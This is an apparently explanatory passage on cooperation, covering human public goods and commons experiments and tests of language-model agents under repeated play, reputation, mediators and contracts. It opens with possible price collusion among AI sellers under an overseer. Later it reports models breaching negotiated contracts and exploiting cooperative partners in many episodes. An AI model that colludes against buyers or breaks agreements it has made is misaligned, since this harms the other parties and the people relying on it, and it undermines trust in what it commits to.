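The overseer lowered the average price by about $4 when sellers were under no special pressure to keep prices up, but by only 10 cents when they were. At $96, a seller earns about $16 per lot instead of $10 or $11, but the sellers' total profit was no higher than without the message, so they must have sold fewer lots. Each lost sale wasted a gain of $20 that a buyer and a seller could have shared.

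High prices can occur without collusion. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, any price from $80 to $100 would clear the market. They also interpret repeated one-cent price cuts as a possible signal between sellers. Struski and colleagues found the same small steps among agents that could not message each other, and they point out that language models may miss the competitive price without colluding.

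## What do studies of people show?

A double auction can work without goodwill because each trade benefits both traders. A public good is harder to provide because it benefits everyone in a group, including those who paid nothing, so each member gains by letting the others pay. Economists study this social dilemma with games in which people decide how much money to put into a common project. They can change the rules halfway through to see how the same people behave under each set.

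### Punishment in a public goods game

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran such a game with 112 students in Zurich. In each period, four players received 20 tokens each and decided how many to contribute. Every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including the contributor. A player's earnings were therefore

20 − (own contribution) + 0.4 × (all four contributions)

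Each player ends with 20 tokens if nobody contributes and 32 if everybody contributes everything. A free rider who keeps all 20 while the others contribute all of theirs ends with 44, and the others end with 24. Contributing a token always costs the contributor 0.6 tokens, so a self-interested player contributes nothing.

Every student played ten periods with punishment and ten without, in one order or the other. In the punishment periods, players saw what the others had contributed and could then assign them punishment points. Each point cut the recipient's earnings for that period by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three points cost 4 and ten points cost 30. Some students stayed in the same group of four throughout ("partners"), while others joined a new random group each period ("strangers"). The table gives average contributions out of 20.

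| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all periods | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last period | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all periods | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, last period | 3.2 | 18.2 |

By the last period without punishment, 53% of partners and 75% of strangers contributed nothing. With punishment, 82.5% of partners contributed everything. Contributions also jumped or fell as soon as the rule changed, before anyone could learn from experience under the new one. Because the same students played under both rules, this is strong evidence that the rule caused the change.

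Players mostly punished free riders, and the further someone's contribution fell below the others' average, the more punishment points they received. Partners who were punished after contributing less than the full 20 raised their contribution in the next period 89% of the time. Punishment also destroyed money, and in the first period groups earned about 40% less with it than without it. As contributions rose, players needed to punish less, and in the last period groups of partners earned about 20% more with punishment than without it, and groups of strangers about 10% more.

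### Who pays for enforcement?

A punisher pays for a benefit that goes to the whole group. Enforcement is therefore a public good itself, and people can free ride on it. This is the second-order problem. (The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi studied sanctioning systems as public goods in 1986.)

Suppose three players contribute all their tokens and Dan contributes none. If each of the three spends 1 token on one punishment point, Dan's earnings fall from 44 to 30.8, which is less than the 32 he would have had by contributing. Two points would leave him with 35.2, so he would still earn more by free riding. If the threat makes Dan contribute from then on, each of the others gains 8 tokens a period, so punishing him can earn partners more than it costs them. But each of the three would earn even more if the other two bought all the points.

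A self-interested player never punishes in the last period, because there are no later periods in which it could benefit him. Dan can foresee this and keep his tokens. Punishing him in the second-to-last period is then pointless too, because he will free ride in the last one anyway, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Punishing those who fail to punish doesn't help, because someone would have to spend tokens on that as well. If all the players are self-interested and know this about each other, the rule should change nothing.

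It changed a great deal in Zurich because many of the students punished at their own expense. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in a working paper of the same title, also ran a version in which nobody met the same person twice, and people still punished free riders, even in the last period. Anger seems to be part of the reason. In a questionnaire, 33 other people imagined contributing 16 tokens in a group where two others gave 14 and 18 and the fourth gave 2. They rated their anger at the fourth member 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. When they imagined contributing only 5 while the others gave 3, 7 and 2, the rating was 3.8.

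The Zurich result therefore supports only a limited claim, because the rule relied on some participants already being willing to punish. It let them discipline those who were unwilling to contribute.

### Moving to the group with sanctions

In both versions of the Zurich experiment, the researchers imposed the rule. In an experiment published in 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let people choose whether to play under it. In each of 30 rounds, 12 players chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then played a public goods game with the others in their group. The researchers multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, a player could then spend a token to make another member lose three tokens or gain one.

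Only 37% of the 84 participants chose the group with sanctions in the first round, and they earned less than the others, 39.2 tokens against 44.3. By the last round, 93% had chosen it. They contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, close to the maximum of 52. The few people left in the other group contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9. Cooperative people sorting themselves into the group with sanctions can't explain much of the final result, because almost everyone was in that group by then, though it may have mattered early on.

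In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. They used the original software and instructions, and announced the criteria for a successful replication in advance. The results from five of the laboratories met all the criteria. The table gives figures for the last round.

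| | Chose sanctions | Contribution with sanctions | Earnings with sanctions | Earnings without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2006) | 93% | 19.3 | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Utrecht | 92% | 18.2 | 49.1 | 41.3 |
| Nuremberg | 88% | 18.9 | 50.6 | 42.0 |
| Bologna | 81% | 16.1 | 48.0 | 41.8 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 | 45.8 | 41.4 |
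| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 | 42.6 | 41.3 |

In Oxford and Warsaw, the difference in earnings was not statistically significant, and in Oxford more than a third of participants ended in the group without sanctions. The initial reluctance to choose sanctions did not replicate either, since at least half the participants in every laboratory did so in the first round. But contributions were much higher with sanctions at every site. Only about 16% to 30% of high contributors punished low contributors, and the rest left it to others. Lo Iacono and colleagues note that they kept the original prices, so it is unclear how expensive punishment could become before the system failed.

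### Talk and sanctions in a shared resource

People who share a common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a pasture, are tempted to take too much rather than give too little. It is hard to keep people out, and what one person takes is no longer there for the others. Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, studied such resources in the laboratory and in the field.

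In the laboratory game, eight players divide their tokens between a safe investment, which pays 5 cents per token, and the shared resource, where the return falls as more tokens go in. If the total invested there is *X*, each token earns 23 − *X*/4 cents. Compared with leaving the resource alone, the group therefore gains

*X*(23 − *X*/4) − 5*X* = 18*X* − *X*²/4

The group's gain is highest at a total investment of *X* = 36 tokens, where it is 324 cents, and it is negative beyond 72 tokens. But a player who adds a token bears only part of the resulting fall in everyone's returns. In the Nash equilibrium each player invests 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and the gain is 128 cents, or 39.5% of the maximum.

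Players who could not talk did about as badly as this, or worse. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports that groups reached 37% of the maximum when each player had 10 tokens and −3% when each had 25. The extra tokens don't change the equilibrium, so the players with 25 overused the resource more than self-interested players who reasoned correctly would have.

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, then tested talk and sanctions, separately and together. When sanctions were allowed, players could pay a fee to fine another player. The table shows the group's gain as a share of the maximum possible when each player had 25 tokens.

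| Rule | Gain | Gain after fines and fees |
|---|---|---|
| One discussion | 55% | – |
| Repeated discussions | 73% | – |
| Sanctions, no discussion | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, imposed sanctions | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, sanctions the group chose | 93% | 90% |

Without discussion, fines and fees used up three quarters of what the group gained from the resource. Players had not agreed on what anyone should take, so they had no shared standard to enforce. Groups that agreed on both a plan and a system of fines rarely had to use the fines. Other groups had the same choice and decided against sanctions, so the groups that adopted them may have been more cooperative to begin with. The difference between 67% and 90% may therefore not be due only to letting people choose.

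Talk doesn't change the payoffs, so a self-interested player could agree to anything and then take as much as before. Ostrom (2010), in *Beyond Markets and States*, therefore describes the success of "cheap talk" as contrary to what game theory predicts. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports that talk also did more than penalties in a later experiment, which replaced the investment decision with a computerised landscape where players moved figures around to harvest tokens.

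### Commons that last

Outside the laboratory, users of a resource often write the rules themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared systems that had lasted for generations with others that had failed, and identified eight design principles that the lasting ones tended to share.

1. The resource has clear boundaries, and so does the group entitled to use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people may take is in proportion to what they put in.
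3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and are themselves users or answer to them.
5. Sanctions start small and increase with repeated or serious breaches.
6. Users have cheap, local ways to settle disputes.
7. Governments accept the users' right to organise.
8. Large systems consist of smaller ones, nested in layers.

One of her cases is Törbel, a Swiss mountain village whose residents signed an agreement about their common pastures in 1483. A rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter, so each owner's herd is limited by their supply of hay. The rule is easy to check by counting the cows when they go up the mountain. A local official fines owners who exceed their limit and keeps half of the money. Because the official profits from enforcing the rule,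 the arrangement deals with the second-order problem without relying on anger.

Changing who makes the rules can also undo cooperation. Many developing countries nationalised land and water in the 1950s and 1960s, which left the limits villagers had set without legal force. Ostrom recounts that the governments often lacked the staff and money to monitor the resources, so in practice anyone could use them. In Nepal, Wai Fung Lam compared more than 100 irrigation systems and found that farmers who ran crude systems of mud, rock and sticks got higher yields than farmers served by modern concrete systems that national agencies ran. This was not an experiment, and the two kinds of system may differ in other ways, but better engineering clearly did not make up for the agencies' shortcomings.

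In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás examined 91 studies relevant to the principles and found the principles well supported. They also split three of them in two, for example separating clear boundaries around the resource from clear boundaries around its users, because a community can have one without the other. Most of this evidence comes from case studies, which show that successful commons tend to follow the principles but don't show that adopting them would rescue a failing one.

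Some of the principles also determine who participates, so their success is partly due to the people they select. According to Ostrom, users who write their own rules tend to admit permanent local residents, because such residents have a long-term stake in the resource and are more likely to be trustworthy.

### Conditional cooperators and free riders

People differ in their willingness to cooperate, even within one laboratory. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr measured these differences in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001). They asked 44 students how much they would contribute to a public good for each possible average contribution by the other three members of their group. The students had a reason to answer seriously because their answers could determine what they actually paid.

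Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when the others did. About 30% were free riders, who contributed nothing whatever the others did. Another 14% matched the others up to about half of the tokens and then contributed less as the others gave more. The conditional cooperators were not self-interested, because they would have earned more by giving nothing, however much the others gave.

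This mix helps explain why cooperation declines without punishment. Conditional cooperators grouped with free riders reduce their contributions, which lowers the average further. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, add that the decline can happen without free riders, because many people want to contribute a little less than others do. For example, if everyone contributes 10 tokens in the first period and then 80% of the previous period's average, contributions fall to 8, then 6.4, and reach 1.3 by the tenth period.

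Punishment makes free riding unprofitable, and once the free riders contribute, conditional cooperators have a reason to contribute too. A small change in the mix of types can therefore have a large effect on the group. One person willing to punish may keep three others cooperating, but if nobody punishes, one free rider may lead the other three to stop.

### When people punish the cooperators

Even in Zurich, some people who contributed more than average received punishment points. Fehr and Gächter list several possible motives, including wanting to earn more than others and revenge by free riders who expected to be punished or already had been. These cases were too rare there to do much damage.

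They were common elsewhere. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). Groups of four stayed together for ten periods without punishment and ten with it, and a punisher could spend 1 token to take 3 from another member. The paper defines antisocial punishment as punishing someone who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. The table gives average contributions out of 20 in four of the cities, rounded to whole tokens.

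| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9 | 18 |
| Melbourne | 5 | 14 |
| Muscat | 10 | 10 |
| Athens | 6 | 6 |

Without punishment, students in Muscat contributed twice as much as those in Melbourne. The opportunity to punish nearly tripled contributions in Melbourne but did not change them in Muscat, so the rule's effect depended heavily on the participants. Allowing punishment also widened the differences between groups. Across all 16 cities, average contributions ranged from about 5 to 12 tokens without punishment and from about 6 to 18 with it.

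The more antisocial punishment there was, the less people contributed. A contributor who loses tokens for contributing has good reason to stop, and a free rider who can retaliate is harder to discipline. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where surveys found weaker disapproval of tax evasion and similar behaviour, and where the rule of law was weaker. With only 16 cities, it is hard to tell which features of these societies made the difference. The problem is not limited to students. *The Limits of Self-Governance in the Presence of Spite* covers younger and older participants in urban and rural Russia. In all four groups, people often punished contributors, and the opportunity to punish did not raise cooperation.

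This also limits what we can conclude from the seven-laboratory replication, whose participants were all in Europe. Lo Iacono and colleagues warn against extending their result to places with different cultural traditions.

### A fine that increased lateness

A rule can also fail because it changes how people see their obligations. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa for *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a few dollars at the time, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Over the following weeks, lateness at those centres roughly doubled, while it stayed about the same at the other four. When the centres abolished the fine in the seventeenth week, parents continued to come late.

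The deterrence condition for the robots in the tunnel implies that a fine smaller than the gain from a breach won't prevent it, but that even a tiny fine should never encourage it. One explanation for the increase in lateness is that the fine replaced parents' guilt. Suppose an extra half hour is worth 12 shekels to a parent, and the guilt of keeping a teacher waiting is as bad as losing 15. The parent comes on time. If paying a 10-shekel fine removes the guilt, the parent gains 2 shekels by coming late. Economists call this crowding out, because the payment displaces another motive. Parents kept coming late after the fine was abolished, which suggests that the motive did not return.

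Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest an explanation that does not involve guilt. Before the fine, parents did not know how severely the centre might treat someone who was often late. They learned from the 10-shekel fine that the consequences were mild. Under either explanation, a much larger fine might have worked. A self-interested parent who felt no guilt and was certain of the consequences would have come late from the start, so the fine could only have reduced lateness.

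The experiments on punishment and the study of fines therefore suggest that a rule that works on people may fail on self-interested agents, and the reverse. Peer punishment may fail among such agents because none of them will pay to punish, while a fine like the one that backfired in Haifa may work because they have no goodwill for it to displace. Since these agents won't punish out of anger, a designer has to reward enforcement, as in Törbel, or build it into the rule itself.

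## Which mechanisms make language-model agents cooperate?

If a designer can't count on participants who will pay to punish free riders, as the Zurich students did, the rules need to give even selfish participants a reason to cooperate. *CoopEval*, the source of the payoffs in Ann and Ben's prisoner's dilemma, compares four such rules: repeated play, reputation, mediators and contracts. Tewolde and colleagues tested each rule on the same language models in the same games, so their results show the effect of changing the rule while the agents stay the same.

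### Repeated play

Suppose Ann and Ben play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability δ of another. Both use a strategy called grim trigger: they cooperate until someone defects, and then defect forever. As long as neither defects, each gets 2 per round. If Ann defects, she gets 3 in that round but only 1 in every later one. From that round on, her expected totals are:

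- cooperating: 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)
- defecting: 3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ ½. If δ, the chance of another round, is 0.8, as in the experiment, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting is worth 7.

The players must not know which round is the last. If they did, both would defect in it, and so also in the round before, and so on back to the first. Punishment failed for the same reason among self-interested players in the public goods game. Under grim trigger, one mistake also ends cooperation for good, because a player who sees a defection never cooperates again. A more forgiving strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It did well in computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980.

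Repeated play can also sustain very unequal arrangements. Under results known as folk theorems, if players are likely enough to meet again, any achievable average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others can force on them. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. Suppose Ann always cooperates and Ben defects in every fourth round. She averages 1.5 and he averages 2.25. Each would get only 1 under permanent defection, so the threat of it can keep both of them to this arrangement.

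### Reputation

Reputation extends the same idea to agents that keep changing partners. If Ann defects against Ben, she may never meet him again, but her next partner, Cara, can see the defection and defect against Ann in return. Cara's record then shows a defection too. When Dan meets Cara, he has to work out whether she was punishing a defector or exploiting a cooperator.

One solution is to label agents good or bad. Everyone starts as good, and an agent becomes bad by defecting against a good partner. Agents cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. Cara stays good after defecting against Ann because Ann was already bad, but Dan can tell this only if he knows both Ann's and Cara's records. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested two versions of reputation. In the simple version, agents see their partner's recent rounds. The detailed version adds the records of the partner's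 earlier partners, and of those partners' partners.

### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. The table gives the payoffs for Ann, one of the two players.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects | Ben delegates |
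|---|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann defects | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann delegates | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating never gives Ann less than any other choice, and it gives her more than defecting if Ben also delegates, so it is weakly dominant. The plan for a lone delegator is essential because, if the mediator cooperated for Ann even when Ben defected, she would get 0 and he would have no reason to delegate.

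### Contracts

A contract moves payoffs from one player to another, depending on what each does. Suppose Ann and Ben agree that a player who defects while the other cooperates must pay the cooperator 1.5.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Ann defects | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Ben does, Ann now gets 0.5 more by cooperating. Any payment above 1 makes cooperation dominant, and the criminal community's penalty has the same threshold. But that penalty only hurts the person who confesses, while a contract payment goes to the other player and leaves the players' total payoff unchanged. In the experiment, payments had to be whole numbers, so the smallest effective payment was 2. A contract took effect only if every player signed it.

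### A theorem about all four rules

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four rules can make cooperation stable. Their result covers any game in which the players choose once and simultaneously, and any outcome that every player prefers to one of the game's Nash equilibria. With a mediator or a contract, the players can reach that outcome's payoffs in equilibrium. With repeated play or detailed reputation, they can do so if the chance of another round is high enough. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means that the players would still want to follow their strategies after someone deviates, so their threats are credible.

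The proofs use versions of grim trigger, and researchers already knew the main idea for each rule. The proofs assume that agents can see the whole history. When agents see only recent rounds, as in the experiment, or only their partners' own records, the paper proves a weaker result, in which the threats need not be credible.

The theorem guarantees that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but universal defection is still an equilibrium. If Ben defects in every round whatever Ann does, she can do no better than defect. If he refuses to delegate and defects, delegating gives her 1, the same as defecting. If he won't sign a contract, her signature has no effect. We therefore can't predict from theory which equilibrium a group of agents will reach.

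### Six models in four dilemmas

The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, the last both with and without reasoning. Each model was instructed to maximise its own total points. The prompts labelled the actions A0, A1 and so on, so the names did not reveal which was cooperative.

Besides the prisoner's dilemma and the traveler's dilemma, the models played a public goods game and a trust game. In the public goods game, three players each have 1 point to keep or contribute, and the game multiplies contributions by 1.5 and divides them equally. In the trust game, Ann decides whether to invest more money with Ben while he decides whether to share the returns. If she invests and he shares, both get 10. If she invests and he keeps everything, he gets 20 and she gets 0. Ben always gains by keeping the returns, so if Ann is careful, she doesn't invest, and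 each gets 4.

Under repeated play and reputation, the models were told that there was an 80% chance of another round, and were shown the last three. To reduce the role of luck, the researchers always ran 15 rounds and weighted each by the chance of reaching it. For mediators and contracts, each model first proposed a design. The models then voted for every proposal they approved of, and the one with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Finally, each model decided whether to delegate to the mediator (or sign the contract) and played the game.

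The researchers ran every combination of models three times in each game, except under the reputation mechanism, where partners changed from round to round. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total. The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is that from full cooperation.

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Average |
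|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Detailed reputation | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Simple reputation | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repeated play | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts raised the average from 0.07 to 0.80 without any change to the models, which is strong evidence that rules matter. The ranking of the best three rules is less certain and could easily be different with other games. Contracts lead mediators on average almost entirely because of the public goods game, and repeated play beat both in the trust game.

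The score without any rule is above zero mainly because GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most games, while the other five almost always defected. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma GPT-4o chose almost at random, while eight more recent models defected essentially every time. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) reports that even older models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, were more inclined to cooperate than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In tests on such models, cooperation that appears to result from a rule could come from the agents' disposition instead.

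### When successful models spread

People may switch to whichever model earns the most, which would change the mix of agents over time. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory. Each model starts with an equal share of the population. At every step, models that earn more than average against the current population gain share, and models that earn less lose share.

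Suppose half of a population always cooperates in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma and the other half always defects. Cooperators earn an average payoff of 1, and defectors earn 2. Defectors earn 1 more than cooperators whatever the mix, so they keep spreading, and the population's average payoff falls from 1.5 towards 1.

Now suppose the game repeats with probability 0.8, and half the population uses grim trigger while the other half always defects. The average payoffs per round are as follows.

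| | Against grim trigger | Against constant defection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Constant defection | 1.4 | 1 | 1.2 |

Grim trigger earns more than defection and spreads, unless it starts with less than a quarter of the population. In that case, its users meet each other too rarely and defection spreads instead. Agents that delegate to the mediator described above can spread from any starting share, because they never earn less than defectors and earn more when they meet each other.

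The simulation ran for 1,000 steps, starting from an equal mix of the six models.

| Rule | Equal mix | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a rule, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. With a rule in place, it favoured models that cooperated with each other. (The method needs a fixed payoff for each pairing, so it doesn't work for reputation, where partners keep changing.)

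Selection changes the agents but not the rule, so these results also show how much the agents matter. Repeated play raised the average by about 0.5, and selection then added another 0.4. Without a rule, selection slightly lowered the average. The near-perfect scores therefore depend on both the rule and the agents that did well under it.

Tewolde and colleagues take these results as a sign that the rules are robust against strong models, but the simulation only changed how common each of the six models was. The models couldn't learn new ways to exploit each other, and the simulation didn't include an agent designed to exploit them.

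### An agent's payoff and the group's welfare

Models differed greatly under the same rule. The next table shows each model's average payoff in the equal mix, on the same scale as before.

| Model | No rule | Repeated play | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
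| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

With a mediator, payoffs ranged from 0.24 for GPT-4o to 0.87 for Gemini with reasoning. GPT-4o often failed to delegate. In some cases, it identified delegating as the dominant choice but still chose at random to stay unpredictable. The best mechanism depended on the model. GPT-4o earned twice as much under repeated play as with a mediator, while Claude earned much more with a mediator than with a contract.

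These numbers don't measure how much each model contributed to the group, and the agent with the lowest payoff can be the one that adds the most to total welfare. Without a rule, GPT-4o had the lowest payoff because it cooperated with models that defected. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that always defect get 1 each. If one of them cooperates half the time instead, its average payoff falls to 0.5, but the other's rises to 2, so their combined payoff rises from 2 to 2.5.

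A high score can likewise come at other agents' expense. No outcome in these games has a higher total than full cooperation, so when one model averages more than it would under full cooperation, others must average less. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 points, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had defected. The group averaged 1.44, close to the maximum. The individual averages varied widely between repeats, but they show that a contract can produce high welfare and still leave one signatory worse off than with no contract. To find out how much a model adds to welfare, an experimenter has to compare whole groups with and without it.

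### What the models proposed

Most of the proposed mediators could support cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of them made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and thereby cooperate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games, the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-4o's designs were likely to fail in both, Qwen's in the traveler's dilemma, and GPT-5.2's in the public goods game.

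Proposed contracts made cooperation weakly dominant 94% of the time in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. Qwen's contracts in the prisoner's dilemma usually made cooperation an equilibrium but not dominant. A payment of exactly 1 would have this effect, because cooperating and defecting would then give the same payoff. The trust game was harder, perhaps because its two players have different roles but a contract had to attach the same payments to both. Claude's contracts succeeded 83% of the time in that game, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models' contracts.

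A group needs only one good proposal, provided its members recognise it. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time. The exceptions were mediators in the public goods game and contracts in the trust game. Once a contract had won the vote, the models nearly always signed it, and cooperating was then an easy decision. Mediators that won the vote led to cooperation less often, because Qwen and GPT-4o often failed to delegate to them.

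### Why rules that are equal in theory differ in practice

The rules differ in how much an agent has to assume about the others. With a good contract, Ann should cooperate whatever Ben does, and delegating to a good mediator can't hurt her. Under repeated play, cooperating benefits her only if Ben is likely to reciprocate, and under reputation she has to predict how strangers will interpret her record. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests a similar explanation, which he calls strategic legibility, meaning how easily an agent can see what a rule changes and use that to decide well.

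The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. Under reputation, 58% of the reasoning mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies, far more than under any other rule. Agents also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history, so an agent had little to gain by building a good reputation. They did punish bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. Many models defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, which gave their next partners a reason to defect in turn.

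The detailed version of reputation did worse than the simple version, apparently because of the additional information, even though it includes what agents need to tell punishment from exploitation. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, reputation tended to work better when models saw fewer past rounds and when another round was less likely. The latter is the opposite of what theory predicts. Repeated play with the same partner was not sensitive to either change, at least when models could see between two and four past rounds.

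Repeated play also becomes less effective when agents can see much longer histories. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play four repeated dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round each time. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. In the other ten, it stayed at 95% or higher. One of the declines was in the prisoner's dilemma, where GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it could see two rounds and 20.6% when it could see 80.

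The content of the history mattered more than its length. When Liu and colleagues replaced the real record with an equally long one full of cooperation, the models went back to cooperating much more. With a long memory, occasional defections and the retaliation for them stay visible for many rounds, and the models tend to continue the pattern. Grim trigger retaliates even more harshly, but it is supposed to deter the first defection, whereas these models defected anyway.

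Changing the agent also increased cooperation. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games. They selected the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to favour cooperation rather than to think further ahead.

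A difference in procedure may also explain the ranking. Agents could propose and vote on a plan under mediators and contracts, but not under repeated play or reputation. Voting helps a group settle on the same equilibrium, and in Ostrom's experiments with people, even non-binding talk raised cooperation sharply. Tewolde acknowledges that the voting stage may have helped mediators and contracts, and that reputation may have done worse because agents couldn't agree on a shared norm for judging records. Letting agents vote on a strategy before repeated play would help separate the effect of voting from the effect of the rules. For now, the results compare particular versions of the four rules.

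### Telling agents that they are similar

Kundu and colleagues also tested whether telling agents how similar they are encourages cooperation. Suppose Ann believes that if she changes her choice, Ben will make the same change with probability *b*. If both are defecting, switching to cooperation gives her 2*b* on average, compared with 1 if she doesn't switch. If both are cooperating, switching to defection gives her 3 − 2*b* on average, compared with 2 if she doesn't switch. In both cases, cooperation is better for her when *b* exceeds one half. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because Ann's choice does not cause Ben's.

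Six of the nine models followed this pattern, always defecting at a stated similarity of 0% and always cooperating at 100%. They reasoned mostly about their own payoff and very little about the group's. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but not at all at 100%.

The source of the similarity score had little effect on how the models behaved. Claude and Gemini responded to the score even when it was described as coming from a comparison of random coin tosses. Models also rated themselves as very similar to other models after reading those models' reasoning, even when their answers to the same questions differed a great deal. A false score could therefore lead an agent to cooperate with a partner that will exploit it.

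When Kundu and colleagues used real similarity scores from tests of moral judgement and personality, the models reached about 0.72 on the scale used above. Kundu and colleagues rank this just above mediators, but the 0.72 comes from the prisoner's dilemma alone, while the 0.70 for mediators is an average over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, mediators reached 0.83 and repeated play reached 0.77, although those results came from different models.

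### Contracts without automatic enforcement

In CoopEval, the software enforced the contracts. It knew exactly what each player had done and transferred the points, and nobody could refuse the transfer. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) criticises comparisons of this kind for largely ignoring the financial costs of the mechanisms. If drafting and enforcing a contract cost each player more than 1 point, Ann and Ben would be better off defecting without one.

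Language models often break contracts that aren't self-enforcing. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had two models negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several weeks, while prices changed and some goods spoiled or went missing. The models breached the agreement and exploited a cooperative partner in 16% to 90% of episodes, depending on the setting. Breaches were common even when the terms were easy to meet. Telling the models not to breach, or adding institutional incentives, lowered the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but also reduced their earnings significantly.

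Automatic enforcement can work in more complicated settings than a payoff table. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) used a board game in which each player pays for moves with coloured chips and may need the other's colour to reach the goal. A player can promise to pay for the other's later moves and then break the promise. With one type of contract, the models agree on which squares each will pay for, and the software transfers the chips when a player reaches one of those squares. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts negotiated by the models could improve cooperation more than ordinary trading did. But the software could track every move, and contracts about effort that nobody can observe are much harder to enforce.

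### Further tests

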